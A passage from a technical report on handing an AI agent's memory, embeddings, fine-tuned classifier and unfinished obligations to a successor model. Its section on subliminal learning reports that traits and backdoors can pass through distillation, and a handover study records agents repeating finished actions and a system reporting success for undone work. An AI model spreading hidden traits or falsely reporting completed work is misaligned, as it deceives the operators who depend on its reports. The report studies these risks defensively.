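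A learned mapping avoids re-embedding for the time being. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained small "adapters" that convert a question's new embedding into the old model's coordinates, so that a search of the old index works again. In the two-number example, the adapter would only have to swap the numbers. For real embedders, it learns a function *g* from texts that both models have embedded, by minimising the average of

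‖*g*(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

Vejendla tried a rotation, a slightly more flexible linear function and a small neural network as adapters. With 20,000 pairs from a store of a million texts, they recovered 95–99% of the results that full re-embedding would give. When the old model was of a much older type, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%.

Those percentages compare the adapter with the new model. Before a switch, the company also needs to know whether the adapter beats the old model, since it could simply keep the old index and embedder. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for 15 pairs of models. In one typical pair, searches with the old model found 83.4% of the relevant texts and searches with the new one found 88.1%. An adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new model's result to match the old model, and the best of five kinds reached 64%.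 Adapters beat the old model in only one of the 15 pairs, by at most 0.44 points.

The gap between the two papers comes partly from how they define a correct result. Vejendla treated as correct the texts that the new model ranked highest, while Zhao and colleagues used separate judgements of which texts answered the question.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a gradual method. The old index retrieves 25 or 50 texts for each question, and the new model embeds and re-ranks only those. The software keeps the new embeddings and embeds the rest of the store in the background. On 8.8 million passages, with 50 candidates per question, the software had embedded less than 4% of the collection after answering the test questions, and the results were within one point of the new model's. Every text still needs a new embedding before the old index can be removed, so the method postpones the work without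 reducing it. In a collection of 45,773 pieces of code with nearly as many questions, the candidates covered the entire collection, so the method postponed none of the work.

None of this is likely to be worth the trouble for a small store. Vejendla claims that adapters cut computing time more than a hundredfold, but that assumes re-embedding a million texts takes about 100 GPU-hours. Elsewhere the same paper gives 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour. At those rates, re-embedding the accounts-payable agent's 300,000 chunks would take between nine minutes and 30 hours of GPU time.

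Adapters make more sense when a provider has already shut down the old embedder, because the company can no longer embed new questions in the old coordinates and so can't keep using the old system. Vejendla warns that an adapter can't be trained in the usual way without access to the old model. That seems too strict if the company has stored each text with its old embedding, because it can create training pairs by embedding the same texts with the new model. But it could also re-embed all its texts, and would then need the adapter only until that finished.

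Other methods deal with narrower problems. *vec2vec*, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translates between embedding models without paired examples, which could help someone who has the embeddings but not the texts. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) reuses the links in an old index to build the new one, but the new embeddings must already exist.

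### Repairing a store after the move

Goyal and Ray also had the successor try to repair inherited stores. They counted a repair as successful if the successor then reached at least 90% of its score with a store built for it from the start. They tried each repair at three budgets. The table shows how many of the 48 histories had a successful repair at any of these budgets, and the median cost of the successful repairs.

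| Repair | Qwen inherits from Llama | Llama inherits from Qwen | Cost per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes, using only the notes | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rewrite the notes, using the full history | 34 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Re-embed the chunks | 48 | 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the fixed-schema records | 48 | 48 | About $0 |

Rewriting notes from the old notes alone failed every time. *MIGRO* proves that a better model can't solve this. If two histories would have produced the same notes, a model that has only the notes can't tell which one happened, so it can't be sure of correctly answering any question on which they differ.

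The full history helped only when the successor could process it. Llama reached its output limit in every attempt and never finished a rewrite, though it might have with a larger limit.

Llama's failure was also avoidable. It had scored 26% higher with Qwen's untouched notes than with its own, so the inherited store was already well above the 90% target before the repair. After the repair, it was below the target in all 48 histories. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of the notes it rewrote. An operator should measure an inherited store before letting the successor repair it, and keep an untouched copy.

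A system can avoid most repairs by never replacing the original with a summary. *MIGRO* keeps every message, apart from some initial clean-up of the text, and chooses what to show the model only when a question arrives. In the paper's example, a user sets a project budget at 17 and later changes it to 18 and then 19, so a store that keeps only the latest figure can't answer a question about the first. Two models that took over a *MIGRO* store from a Qwen model did as well as they did with stores rebuilt from the full history. Phi scored 49.7 with both, and Mistral scored 45.5 with the inherited store and 45.2 with the rebuilt one. A million tokens of history took up less than 2 MB.

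The developers ran these tests on their own system, using open models and benchmark conversations. This kind of memory store is a complete, compressed transcript, so the legal limits on keeping transcripts apply to all of it.

### What export tools and agent files carry

Chat services now offer to move a person's memory from one assistant to another. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that after one copy-and-paste Claude "picks up right where you left off". The instructions in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describe a more limited transfer. The user gives the old assistant a prompt that asks for every stored memory, with its date and in the user's own words where possible, and pastes the answer into Claude. Claude then extracts what it identifies as key information and saves it as separate entries.

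Two models therefore rewrite the memory on the way, and either can leave something out. The prompt asks the old assistant to confirm that its list is complete, but the assistant may be wrong, so the user should compare the list with the memory page in the old service's settings, if it has one. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in imported memories and may drop personal details unrelated to work. To export from Claude, a user can copy the entries from the settings page or ask Claude to write them out verbatim. Copying from the page is safer because no model has to reproduce the text.

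Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes how to upload a full chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude. This transfers the chats themselves, not just another model's notes on them. All of these tools are for people who use chat apps, and a company can't use them to move the memory store of an agent it built itself.

For such agents there are file formats. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, publishes an open one. According to Letta's *AgentFile (.af)*, a file contains:

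- the names of the language model and the embedder, and the context limit
- the system prompt and the "memory blocks", short texts that are always in the agent's prompt
- the complete message history, with a mark on the messages currently in the prompt
- the tools with their source code, the rules for using them and their configuration values

Letta's *Agent File (.af)*, the format's code repository, claims that an exported file contains everything needed to recreate the exact same agent, but adds that the format doesn't yet support archival memory, where a Letta agent keeps the texts it has to search for. If the accounts-payable agent ran on Letta, an export would include notes stored in its memory blocks but omit those in archival memory. Letta also blanks passwords and keys on export, which suits a handover.

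If an operator imports the file and changes only the model name, the successor starts with the predecessor's recent messages in its prompt. In the experiments on inherited histories, stronger models picked up weaker models' habits this way. The operator should clear those messages before starting the successor.

Other companies' software can load an agent file only after someone converts it. Letta lists converters as future work, along with a way to update old files when the format changes. An agent file is therefore a useful backup for a Letta user, but it may be unreliable as a long-term archive. A company should also export its notes and records as plain text or a spreadsheet, which any later system can read.

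### A route for the accounts-payable agent

The company should divide the notes that are still in use by what they contain. Many of them state a fact that a payment depends on, such as a supplier's terms, currency or contact, and these belong in fixed-schema records. Staff already have to attach a source and an approver to each note, so they can fill in the record at the same time. An invented example:

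| Supplier | Field | Value | Valid from | Source | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Payment terms | 30 days | 1 December 2025 | Contract | Head of accounts payable |
| 112 | Payment terms | 45 days | 1 June 2026 | Contract amendment | Head of accounts payable |

The earlier row stays because an invoice from May still falls under the old terms. A model can propose entries, but a clerk should check each one against its source, since a wrong record looks as authoritative as a correct one.

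Goyal and Ray copied their schema from a script. The company can't do that, but it can check how many of 50 randomly chosen notes fit its proposed fields. If 15 don't fit, it should look for a missing field, but it shouldn't force every note into the schema. A note such as "Often overcharges at the end of the quarter" is a useful warning even though it would make a poor database entry. The company should pass such notes to the successor unchanged, with their sources. If one is wrong or too thin, the company should have it rewritten from the transcripts while it still has them, rather than from the notes alone.

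The company already has to build a new search index covering only what the successor inherits, so changing the embedding model at the same time adds little work. IT should also add keyword search, because embeddings work poorly for invoice numbers and supplier codes.

Each index should be labeled with the name and version of its embedder, and the software should refuse to search or add to it with any other embedder. Checking the number of dimensions wouldn't have caught the mixture in Goyal and Ray's test. Until the switch, every new record has to go into both the old and new indexes.

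Before the switch, a clerk writes 100 questions with answers taken from the contracts and the ledger. The successor answers them once with the inherited notes and records, and once with its own notes, written from the same suppliers' transcripts. If it does much better with its own notes, the company should use those after a clerk has checked them. If the scores are close, or it does better with the inherited store, the company should keep the inherited store unchanged. A 20-question version of the test can reveal a severe problem but is too imprecise to justify a move.

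The company can then delete the old index, including its backups. It shouldn't keep the embeddings, because researchers can decode text from them even though they are stored as numbers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* extends this to embeddings from an unknown model. Even after the emails are deleted, an old index may still reveal what suppliers wrote in them.

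## When what the system learned is stored in its weights

The company can copy its agent's notes and rebuild its search index, but it can't do either with its invoice classifier. Suppose the classifier sorts each incoming invoice into one of eight groups, such as "ready to pay", "no purchase order" and "possible duplicate". The company made it by fine-tuning a general-purpose base model on 3,000 invoices that clerks had sorted. What the classifier learned is in its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, which nobody can read as a list of rules.

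### Why an add-on fits only one base model

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. For a table W, LoRA learns a correction from two thin tables, B and A:

adapted table = W + BA

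If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, the correction needs only 16,000. The 8 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

A correction is only right for the base model it was trained on. Suppose the old base model multiplies an input by 3 and the task requires multiplying by 5, so training stores a correction of +2. If the new base model multiplies by 4, the same correction makes it multiply by 6 instead of 5.

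Often the old adapter won't even load on the new model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies phones that learn their owner's preferences through an adapter, which stops working when the manufacturer updates the base model. One of the updates in the study, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, cut the number of layers from 28 to 24, replaced three quarters of the attention layers with another type and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Some of the tables the old adapter corrected no longer exist in the new model.

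An adapter that loads may still give wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues copied adapters to a refreshed Qwen3-4B with the same architecture, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the new model got 23% of the questions previously answered correctly wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached old adapters to several updated versions of Llama 3.1 8B and got the best result with the version that had been through the most updates. The damage therefore depends on what an update changes, and a small update isn't necessarily safe.

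### What happens to customers' fine-tuned models

When a provider retires a base model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. The suggested replacements, such as GPT-5.4 mini for GPT-3.5 Turbo, have not been fine-tuned on the customer's data.

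OpenAI is due to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants on 14 January 2027. It had promised access until the base model was "deprecated", which confused some customers because GPT-4.1 has been deprecated since October. A reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explained that access ends when the base model shuts down. The November version of OpenAI's page confirms this.

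OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to create a new fine-tuning job. A customer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote that only GPT-4.1 variants could be fine-tuned on examples, and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. If that is still so, a model trained just before the deadline will work for little more than a week.

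These customers need another provider, an open model or a way to do without fine-tuning. OpenAI says it may sell some developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown, which could give them more time to switch.

A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no such deadline. It can replace the rest of the agent and leave the classifier on its old base. For a narrow task that the classifier still does well, this is probably the best choice, as long as someone maintains the old software.

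### Four ways to replace a fine-tuned model

| Route | What it requires | What to save before the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the original data | Inputs with correct labels, and a new model that the company can fine-tune | The labelled data and training settings |
| Train the successor on the old model's outputs (distillation) | Inputs, with or without labels, and the old model's answers to them | Those answers, with the probability of each label |
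| Transfer the adapter or weight difference | The weights of both models, usually with closely matching architectures | The adapter, the exact old base and its settings |
| Write rules and examples for the successor's prompt | Labelled cases and someone who knows the work | The cases and the clerks' reasons |

In distillation, the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student. If the provider shuts down the teacher, the company can use only the answers it has already recorded. The company should therefore record the old classifier's answers for all the invoices it may use, even if it expects to retrain on the clerks' labels.

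### Retraining compared with distillation

Chen and colleagues compared most of these routes on a task much like invoice sorting. The model had to predict from a film's description which of 15 tags a particular person would give it. For each of 19 people, they trained an adapter on three quarters of the person's films and tested it on the rest. They then moved each person's adapter to a newer base model.

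For distillation, the old model gave a probability for each of the 15 tags, and the new model learned to match them without seeing the person's own choices. Training minimised the following sum over the tags, which is zero when the two models agree exactly:

Σ p_old(tag) × log(p_old(tag) / p_new(tag))

If the old model gives a film 60% for "dark comedy" and 40% for "violence", the student model learns that both tags were plausible. Training on the full probabilities instead of only the top tag raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points. A company should save the probabilities too, if the provider's API returns them.

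The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

| Method | Qwen 1.7B → 2B | Qwen 4B → newer 4B | Phi-3.5 → Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the person's adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with a general adapter | 38.9%, 47% newly wrong | 46.7%, 38% | 43.3%, 38% |
| Retraining on the person's labels | 56.7%, 21% | 61.2%, 15% | 57.2%, 17% |
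| Distillation on the person's films | 56.2%, 14% | 59.5%, 15% | 56.7%, 13% |
| Distillation on other people's films | 53.8%, 14% | 58.0%, 13% | 55.1%, 13% |
| Distillation on films the new model made up | 53.1%, 16% | 56.7%, 15% | 54.9%, 15% |
| Eight labelled examples in the prompt | 39.4%, 46% | 49.8%, 32% | 50.9%, 27% |

Distillation on the person's own films came within 1.7 points of retraining. That gap is smaller than the average change of two or three points from repeating the same retraining run for the same person. When Chen and colleagues used a teacher without the person's adapter, accuracy was only about 44%, so the student was learning the person's preferences from the teacher.

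Distillation worked this well partly because the old model had trained on the same films and could often reproduce the person's tags. Distillation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, while retraining corrects more of the mistakes. This is why distillation produced fewer newly wrong answers in two of the three updates without being more accurate.

Retraining did better than distillation on two other tasks. In the first, each of 100 people had a model that predicted their product ratings. Retraining on 450 labelled reviews per person gave 75.1% accuracy. Distillation gave 74.5% with all 450 reviews but 72.9% with only 128, so keeping more inputs mattered more than keeping the labels. In the second, writing news headlines in a person's style, retraining did better for nine of the ten people in each update.

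Chen and colleagues used small models and public benchmark data. The films had no usable dates, so the team couldn't test whether an old model's preferences had gone out of date. The computing required is unlikely to decide the matter for a company, since one distillation took 38 minutes on a phone.

If the inputs are gone, a model can generate new ones. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) generates examples, filters them and has the old model answer them. It reports results as good as or better than the original adapter's, although in a few cases the generating model misunderstood the task. In the film test, the new model scored 1.3 to 2.2 points lower than the old one with generated descriptions, and adding a version of the *Trans-LoRA* filter made little difference.

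### Moving the weights directly

A company that holds the weights can try adding what fine-tuning changed in the old model to the new base:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

Adding the difference in weights to the new version needs no training. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that the result was often about as good as fine-tuning the new version. For example, taking the difference from Llama 3.1 and adding it to the Llama 3.0 base produced a model that followed instructions well. Those are neighbouring versions of one model, which favours the method. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns the weights of the two versions before adding the difference, also without new data or retraining. For models with different numbers of layers, it only suggests approaches, such as removing layers or repeating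 the last one.

The method can fail badly between less similar models. Chen and colleagues used LoRASuite, a published method, to map adapters from Phi-3.5 to Phi-4 and got 8.9% accuracy, while the new base model scored 26.3% without an adapter. They had to write their own version of LoRASuite because the released code didn't support these models, so the original might have done better.

*GRAFT* (2026) uses the old adapter as a starting point for further training on the new base. In the film test, though, retraining from a copied adapter was 1.0 point worse than retraining from a general one on the refreshed Qwen model, and 4.5 points worse on Phi-4. Copying is quick to test after a minor update, but a company shouldn't base its plans on it.

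### Writing the behaviour down

The successor may not need fine-tuning if someone can explain the task to it. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, the new models scored 6 to 15 points below the old ones in the film test, but these models had at most about four billion parameters. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models did better with retrieved examples than with fine-tuning for each user. They didn't test written rules, which suit invoices better than a person's taste in films.

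For the classifier, clerks could write a short definition of each group, with a few difficult examples. The successor sorts a few hundred of the old training invoices using these definitions, and the clerks review its errors. If it keeps putting partial deliveries under "ready to pay", they add a rule about delivery notes. Clerks can check and correct such rules, and the company can reuse them for the next model. The company should try this first, and fine-tune only if the successor still scores clearly below the old classifier.

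### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can copy habits from text in its prompt, but removing the text ends that influence. Distillation changes the successor's weights and can pass on traits that don't appear in the training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes this effect.

The basic experiment starts with a teacher model told to love an animal, such as the cat. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and software discards any answer containing anything else. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, is then fine-tuned on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's.

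Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with 10,000 number lists and Qwen2.5-7B. In one series, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32. Removing the system message that the same student had seen in training reduced the share to 12.9%. The effect almost vanished at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

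*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal calculations. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student model with the same base learns to imitate those changes by acquiring a similar vector, which also makes it love owls. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector didn't produce the preference, and students didn't learn it from number lists either.

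How a preference affects the numbers a model writes depends on the base model. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, another open model, with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly biased Qwen had written. This would explain why the effect seldom passes between unrelated models.

A student model can still pick up its teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small open models and counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows some of their results. The gains are medians for only the students that exceeded every comparison student.

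| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also found that traits transfer with full fine-tuning, so avoiding adapters doesn't reliably prevent this. Changing the base model helps much more, but according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. An agent's transcripts are closer to that case than lists of numbers are.

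*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) and a skill, counting letters, can pass this way as well as preferences. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, though it stayed below the teacher's. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait could pass through a judge model's scores alone in 17 of 48 experimental designs. A classifier's label probabilities are also just scores, so they aren't guaranteed to be safe just because they are narrow.

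The risk is probably small for the invoice classifier, especially if the new model comes from another provider. The company can't easily tell whether two models from the same provider share a base. Training a whole successor agent on the old agent's transcripts is riskier, because that agent can make payments and a filter for suspicious words wouldn't catch the problem. If the company does either, it should test the result on matters outside the training data, using the system message the agent will use in service, because a test with a different message could miss the trait. Specialists with access to the weights may also be able to identify traits by inspecting the student's adapter, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) did without seeing the training data.

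### The invoice classifier

Before the shutdown, the company should export:

- the 3,000 training invoices with the clerks' labels, and any later corrections, which may exist only in the agent's transcripts
- the definitions of the eight groups, the classifier's prompt and its training settings
- the old classifier's answer and probabilities for every invoice the company may use in training or testing
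- the adapter and the exact base model, if the company holds them

An adapter can reveal information about the data it was trained on, so it needs a deletion date just as the invoices do.

The company also needs test cases that neither classifier was trained on. The old classifier was trained on the 3,000 invoices, so its score on them would be too high. A clerk should label 500 randomly chosen invoices received since the training, without seeing either classifier's answers. At a minute each, this takes a little over eight hours. If a classifier gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a sample of 100.

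A random sample will contain few cases from rare groups. If 2% of invoices are possible duplicates, the sample will include only about ten. The company should collect extra cases until it has 100 duplicates and score these separately. If the new classifier finds all 100, the company can be about 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 3% of duplicates. The clerk should also list every invoice that the old classifier sorted correctly but the new one did not, because one large duplicate payment can cost more than many harmless errors.

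If written rules aren't enough, the invented company should retrain on the clerks' labels. It has plenty of them, and retraining can correct the old classifier's mistakes. Retraining is also the better choice when the categories have changed or the company doesn't trust the old model. But if most of the labels are the old classifier's unchecked answers, retraining on them amounts to distillation.

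Distillation makes more sense if the clerks' labels are lost, or if the company has only a few hundred labels but thousands of unlabelled invoices. It may also suit a department that wants to change as few decisions as possible and already knows where the old classifier goes wrong. The company can combine the methods by using clerks' labels where it has them and the old classifier's probabilities elsewhere. It can then compare the versions on a separate set of labelled invoices and keep the best one. It should save the 500 test cases for a final check, because using them to choose a version would inflate that version's score.

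## Transferring unfinished work and promises

The invoice classifier leaves no unfinished work because it processes each invoice immediately. The accounts-payable agent has 37 open obligations, including five promises to suppliers. Its successor needs information about what remains to be done and what it must leave alone. A person has to decide whether the company will keep each promise.

### Choices, effects, obligations and promises

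*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a small invoice case. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send its receipt. The agent selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment succeeds. A second model then takes over before the first has sent the receipt. The last row of the table adds a promise that isn't in the paper's case.

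| Kind of commitment | In the invoice case | What the successor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted choice | The user confirmed INV-42 | Keep to INV-42 |
| Effect already produced | The agent paid INV-42 | Leave the payment alone, because repeating it would charge the user twice |
| Open obligation | Nobody has sent the receipt | Send it and check that it arrived |
| Promise to a third party | The agent told the supplier to expect the receipt by Friday | Send it by Friday, unless the supplier agrees to another date |

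An accepted choice limits the successor even if nobody has acted on it yet. Once the user has confirmed INV-42, the successor can't instead pay an invoice it considers more urgent. Obligations and promises differ in who can cancel them. The user can withdraw the request for a receipt but can't release the company from a promise the agent has made to the supplier.

### Why a transcript doesn't settle what is done

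A transcript records all four kinds as sentences. "I'll pay INV-42 now" may come before a successful payment, a refusal by the bank, or a timeout that leaves it unclear whether the money moved. The user's confirmation may be only "yes, that one". A later message may cancel an earlier request, and a promise to the supplier may be in a different transcript.

Models make mistakes about the current state of a task even when they have its whole history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) presents 739 artificial tasks that one model began and another continued. The second model passed a task only if it met every requirement, such as keeping the user's earlier choice, using corrected facts and not repeating a finished operation. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

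| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

The 27-point gap between the last two rows somewhat overstates the difficulty. Many tasks required the model to report the current state, so the model in the last row already had much of the answer. Still, a successor given the full history failed more than 40% of the tasks.

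A correct record doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. In one task, the first model had already changed the delivery address on an order, and the structured record showed this. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and filed the final report, but Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 changed the address again. These were the only two repeats in 114 runs where the structured record plainly showed the change. Changing an address twice does no harm, but repeating a payment would cost money, so the company shouldn't rely only on the successor to read the record correctly.

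The structured record's advantage also depends on how the answers are scored. When Li and colleagues required the reported order status to match as well, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with the recent transcript, although chance could explain the difference for four of them. A successor should therefore check the status in the live system before it acts, however good its notes are.

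### Fixing the list before the successor plans

Deng and colleagues call their method Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion. The frontier is a point at which some progress is fixed and some work is still open, and the residual is the open work. If *s* is the current state, *F* the fixed progress (choices and effects) and *O* the set of open obligations, a continuation σ is valid only if

Exec(σ; *s*) ∧ Preserve(σ; *F*) ∧ Complete(σ; *O*).

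In words, the successor must be able to carry out σ from the current state, σ must leave the fixed progress intact, and it must complete every open obligation. The method has six steps:

1. Software reads the request, the history, the current state and the receipts that tools have returned. It lists the choices that the user accepted and the effects that have a receipt. A sentence in the transcript claiming that a payment went through isn't enough.
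2. It compares this progress with the original request to find what remains. Fixed rules do this where the tools and requests have a regular structure. In customer-service conversations, a model extracts the obligations.
3. It freezes the list before the successor proposes anything. (Deng and colleagues call the list a contract, in the programmer's sense.)
4. The successor writes a plan for all the remaining work. Where possible, it rehearses on a copy of the system, so that it can see what each tool would return.
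5. Software compares the whole plan with the list before allowing any change to the live system.
6. The plan runs, and software marks an obligation as complete only when the live system returns matching evidence. Results from the rehearsal don't count.

The comparison in step 5 includes a simple test of coverage. If cov(*v*) is the set of obligations that step *v* of the plan deals with, then

cov(*v*₁) ∪ cov(*v*₂) ∪ … ∪ cov(*v*ₙ) = *O*.

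For INV-42, the frozen list protects the payment and has one open item: delivering the receipt file to the verified recipient. If the successor proposes to check the invoice's status and report success, a guard that inspects actions one at a time would allow both, because neither is forbidden. The coverage test rejects the plan because no step delivers the receipt. Software also rejects a plan that pays INV-42 again. An acceptable plan sends the receipt, uses the identifier from that transmission to check whether it arrived, and only then reports success.

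If a step fails after the live system has changed, the attempt ends. The method doesn't undo the earlier steps, and the next attempt needs a new list based on the system's new state.

### Accuracy, cost and the duties that the list missed

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks, two of which simulate customer service for a shop and an airline. A cheaper model started each task and a stronger one took over. When GPT-5.4-mini started and GPT-5.5 took over, the method completed 70.8% of tasks on average, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at 34.6% of the cost. When GPT-5.6 Luna started and Sol took over, it completed 70.8%, compared with 70.0% for Sol alone, at 22.0% of the cost. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 started and Sol took over, the completion rate was 5.0 percentage points lower than for Sol alone, at 57.4% of the cost.

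Those savings come largely from using a cheap model for the early work, which a company retiring an agent isn't trying to do. A comparison of four ways for GPT-5.5 to take over from GPT-5.4-mini is more useful here.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a list | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a frozen list, and checks on one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
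| With a frozen list and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the full method | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The list alone added about three points. Most of the gain came from making the successor plan to the end and checking the plan before and during execution. Building the lists cost about $1 of the $38.80. Software rejected 43 plans, 25 of them because they left an obligation uncovered.

The method can't catch an obligation that is missing from the list. In an audit, the lists contained 62 of 68 (91.2%) obligations to make a lasting change in a system. In the six missing cases, the request implied a change without naming what to change. Later checks stopped four of these tasks, but in the other two the system reported success without having done the work. Freezing the list makes such an omission harder to repair, because a successor that notices the missing duty can't add it. The guarantee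 also doesn't cover obligations to tell someone something, since these may produce no receipt.

A register that finds 37 obligations with the same recall would be missing three or four more. The figure for an accounts department could be better or worse, because this recall comes from single tasks handed over partway through rather than promises accumulated over 14 months. The company should lock the list so that the successor can't change it, but let a named person reopen it.

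### Idempotency keys and sagas

Programmers have long dealt with requests that may or may not have succeeded. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Payments aren't naturally idempotent, so many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The caller can therefore resend the request safely after a timeout.

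A change of agent can defeat this protection. Many harnesses generate a random key for each request, so if the successor retries its predecessor's payment with a fresh key, the service will treat it as a new payment. The company should hand over the keys of all unfinished and recent payments, or build keys from facts that both agents know, such as the supplier, the invoice and the instalment. The key needs to include the instalment because invoice 4417, the disputed order for paper, might need two legitimate payments. Services may discard keys after a short time, so the successor has to check the ledger for older payments. Keys don't stop the predecessor from starting new payments. Preventing that requires fencing, which means making systems reject the predecessor's actions once authority has moved.

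In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to manage a long transaction that can't be completed all at once. The programmer divides the work into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and writes a compensating step *C*ᵢ for each step that may need reversing. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. For example, if the agent has reserved €2,000 in the budget and paid it as a deposit, and the supplier then rejects the order, the system reclaims the deposit and then releases the reservation.

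Compensating for a completed step doesn't fully undo it. A supplier may be slow to refund a deposit, and a sent email can only be corrected. For each unfinished sequence, the successor needs to know the last completed step and how to compensate for it. The company has to write these compensating steps itself, because the method in *Do Not Restart* can stop partway through without reversing anything.

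### Who has to keep the agent's promises

The best-known decision on this question is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the same answer ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal wrote that the airline had in effect suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

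The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's statement as a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. On that reasoning, a supplier that would have acted the same way without the agent's email might have no claim. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so its direct authority is limited. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

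In the Air Canada case, Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. A company that has deleted its agent's emails could be in the same position in a dispute with a supplier that has kept them.

A German court went further in May 2026, in a case where a beauty-treatment company's chatbot had falsely described the company's managing directors as medical specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to the law firm CMS, the company would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment, published by the consumer association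 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records that the company had already altered the chatbot so that it could no longer make such claims. Replacing a system probably won't end a company's responsibility for what the old one said either. Later that month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that a search engine's AI-written overviews are the operator's own content.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found no similar decision in the United States as of June. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants in civil cases from blaming the harm on an AI system's autonomy.

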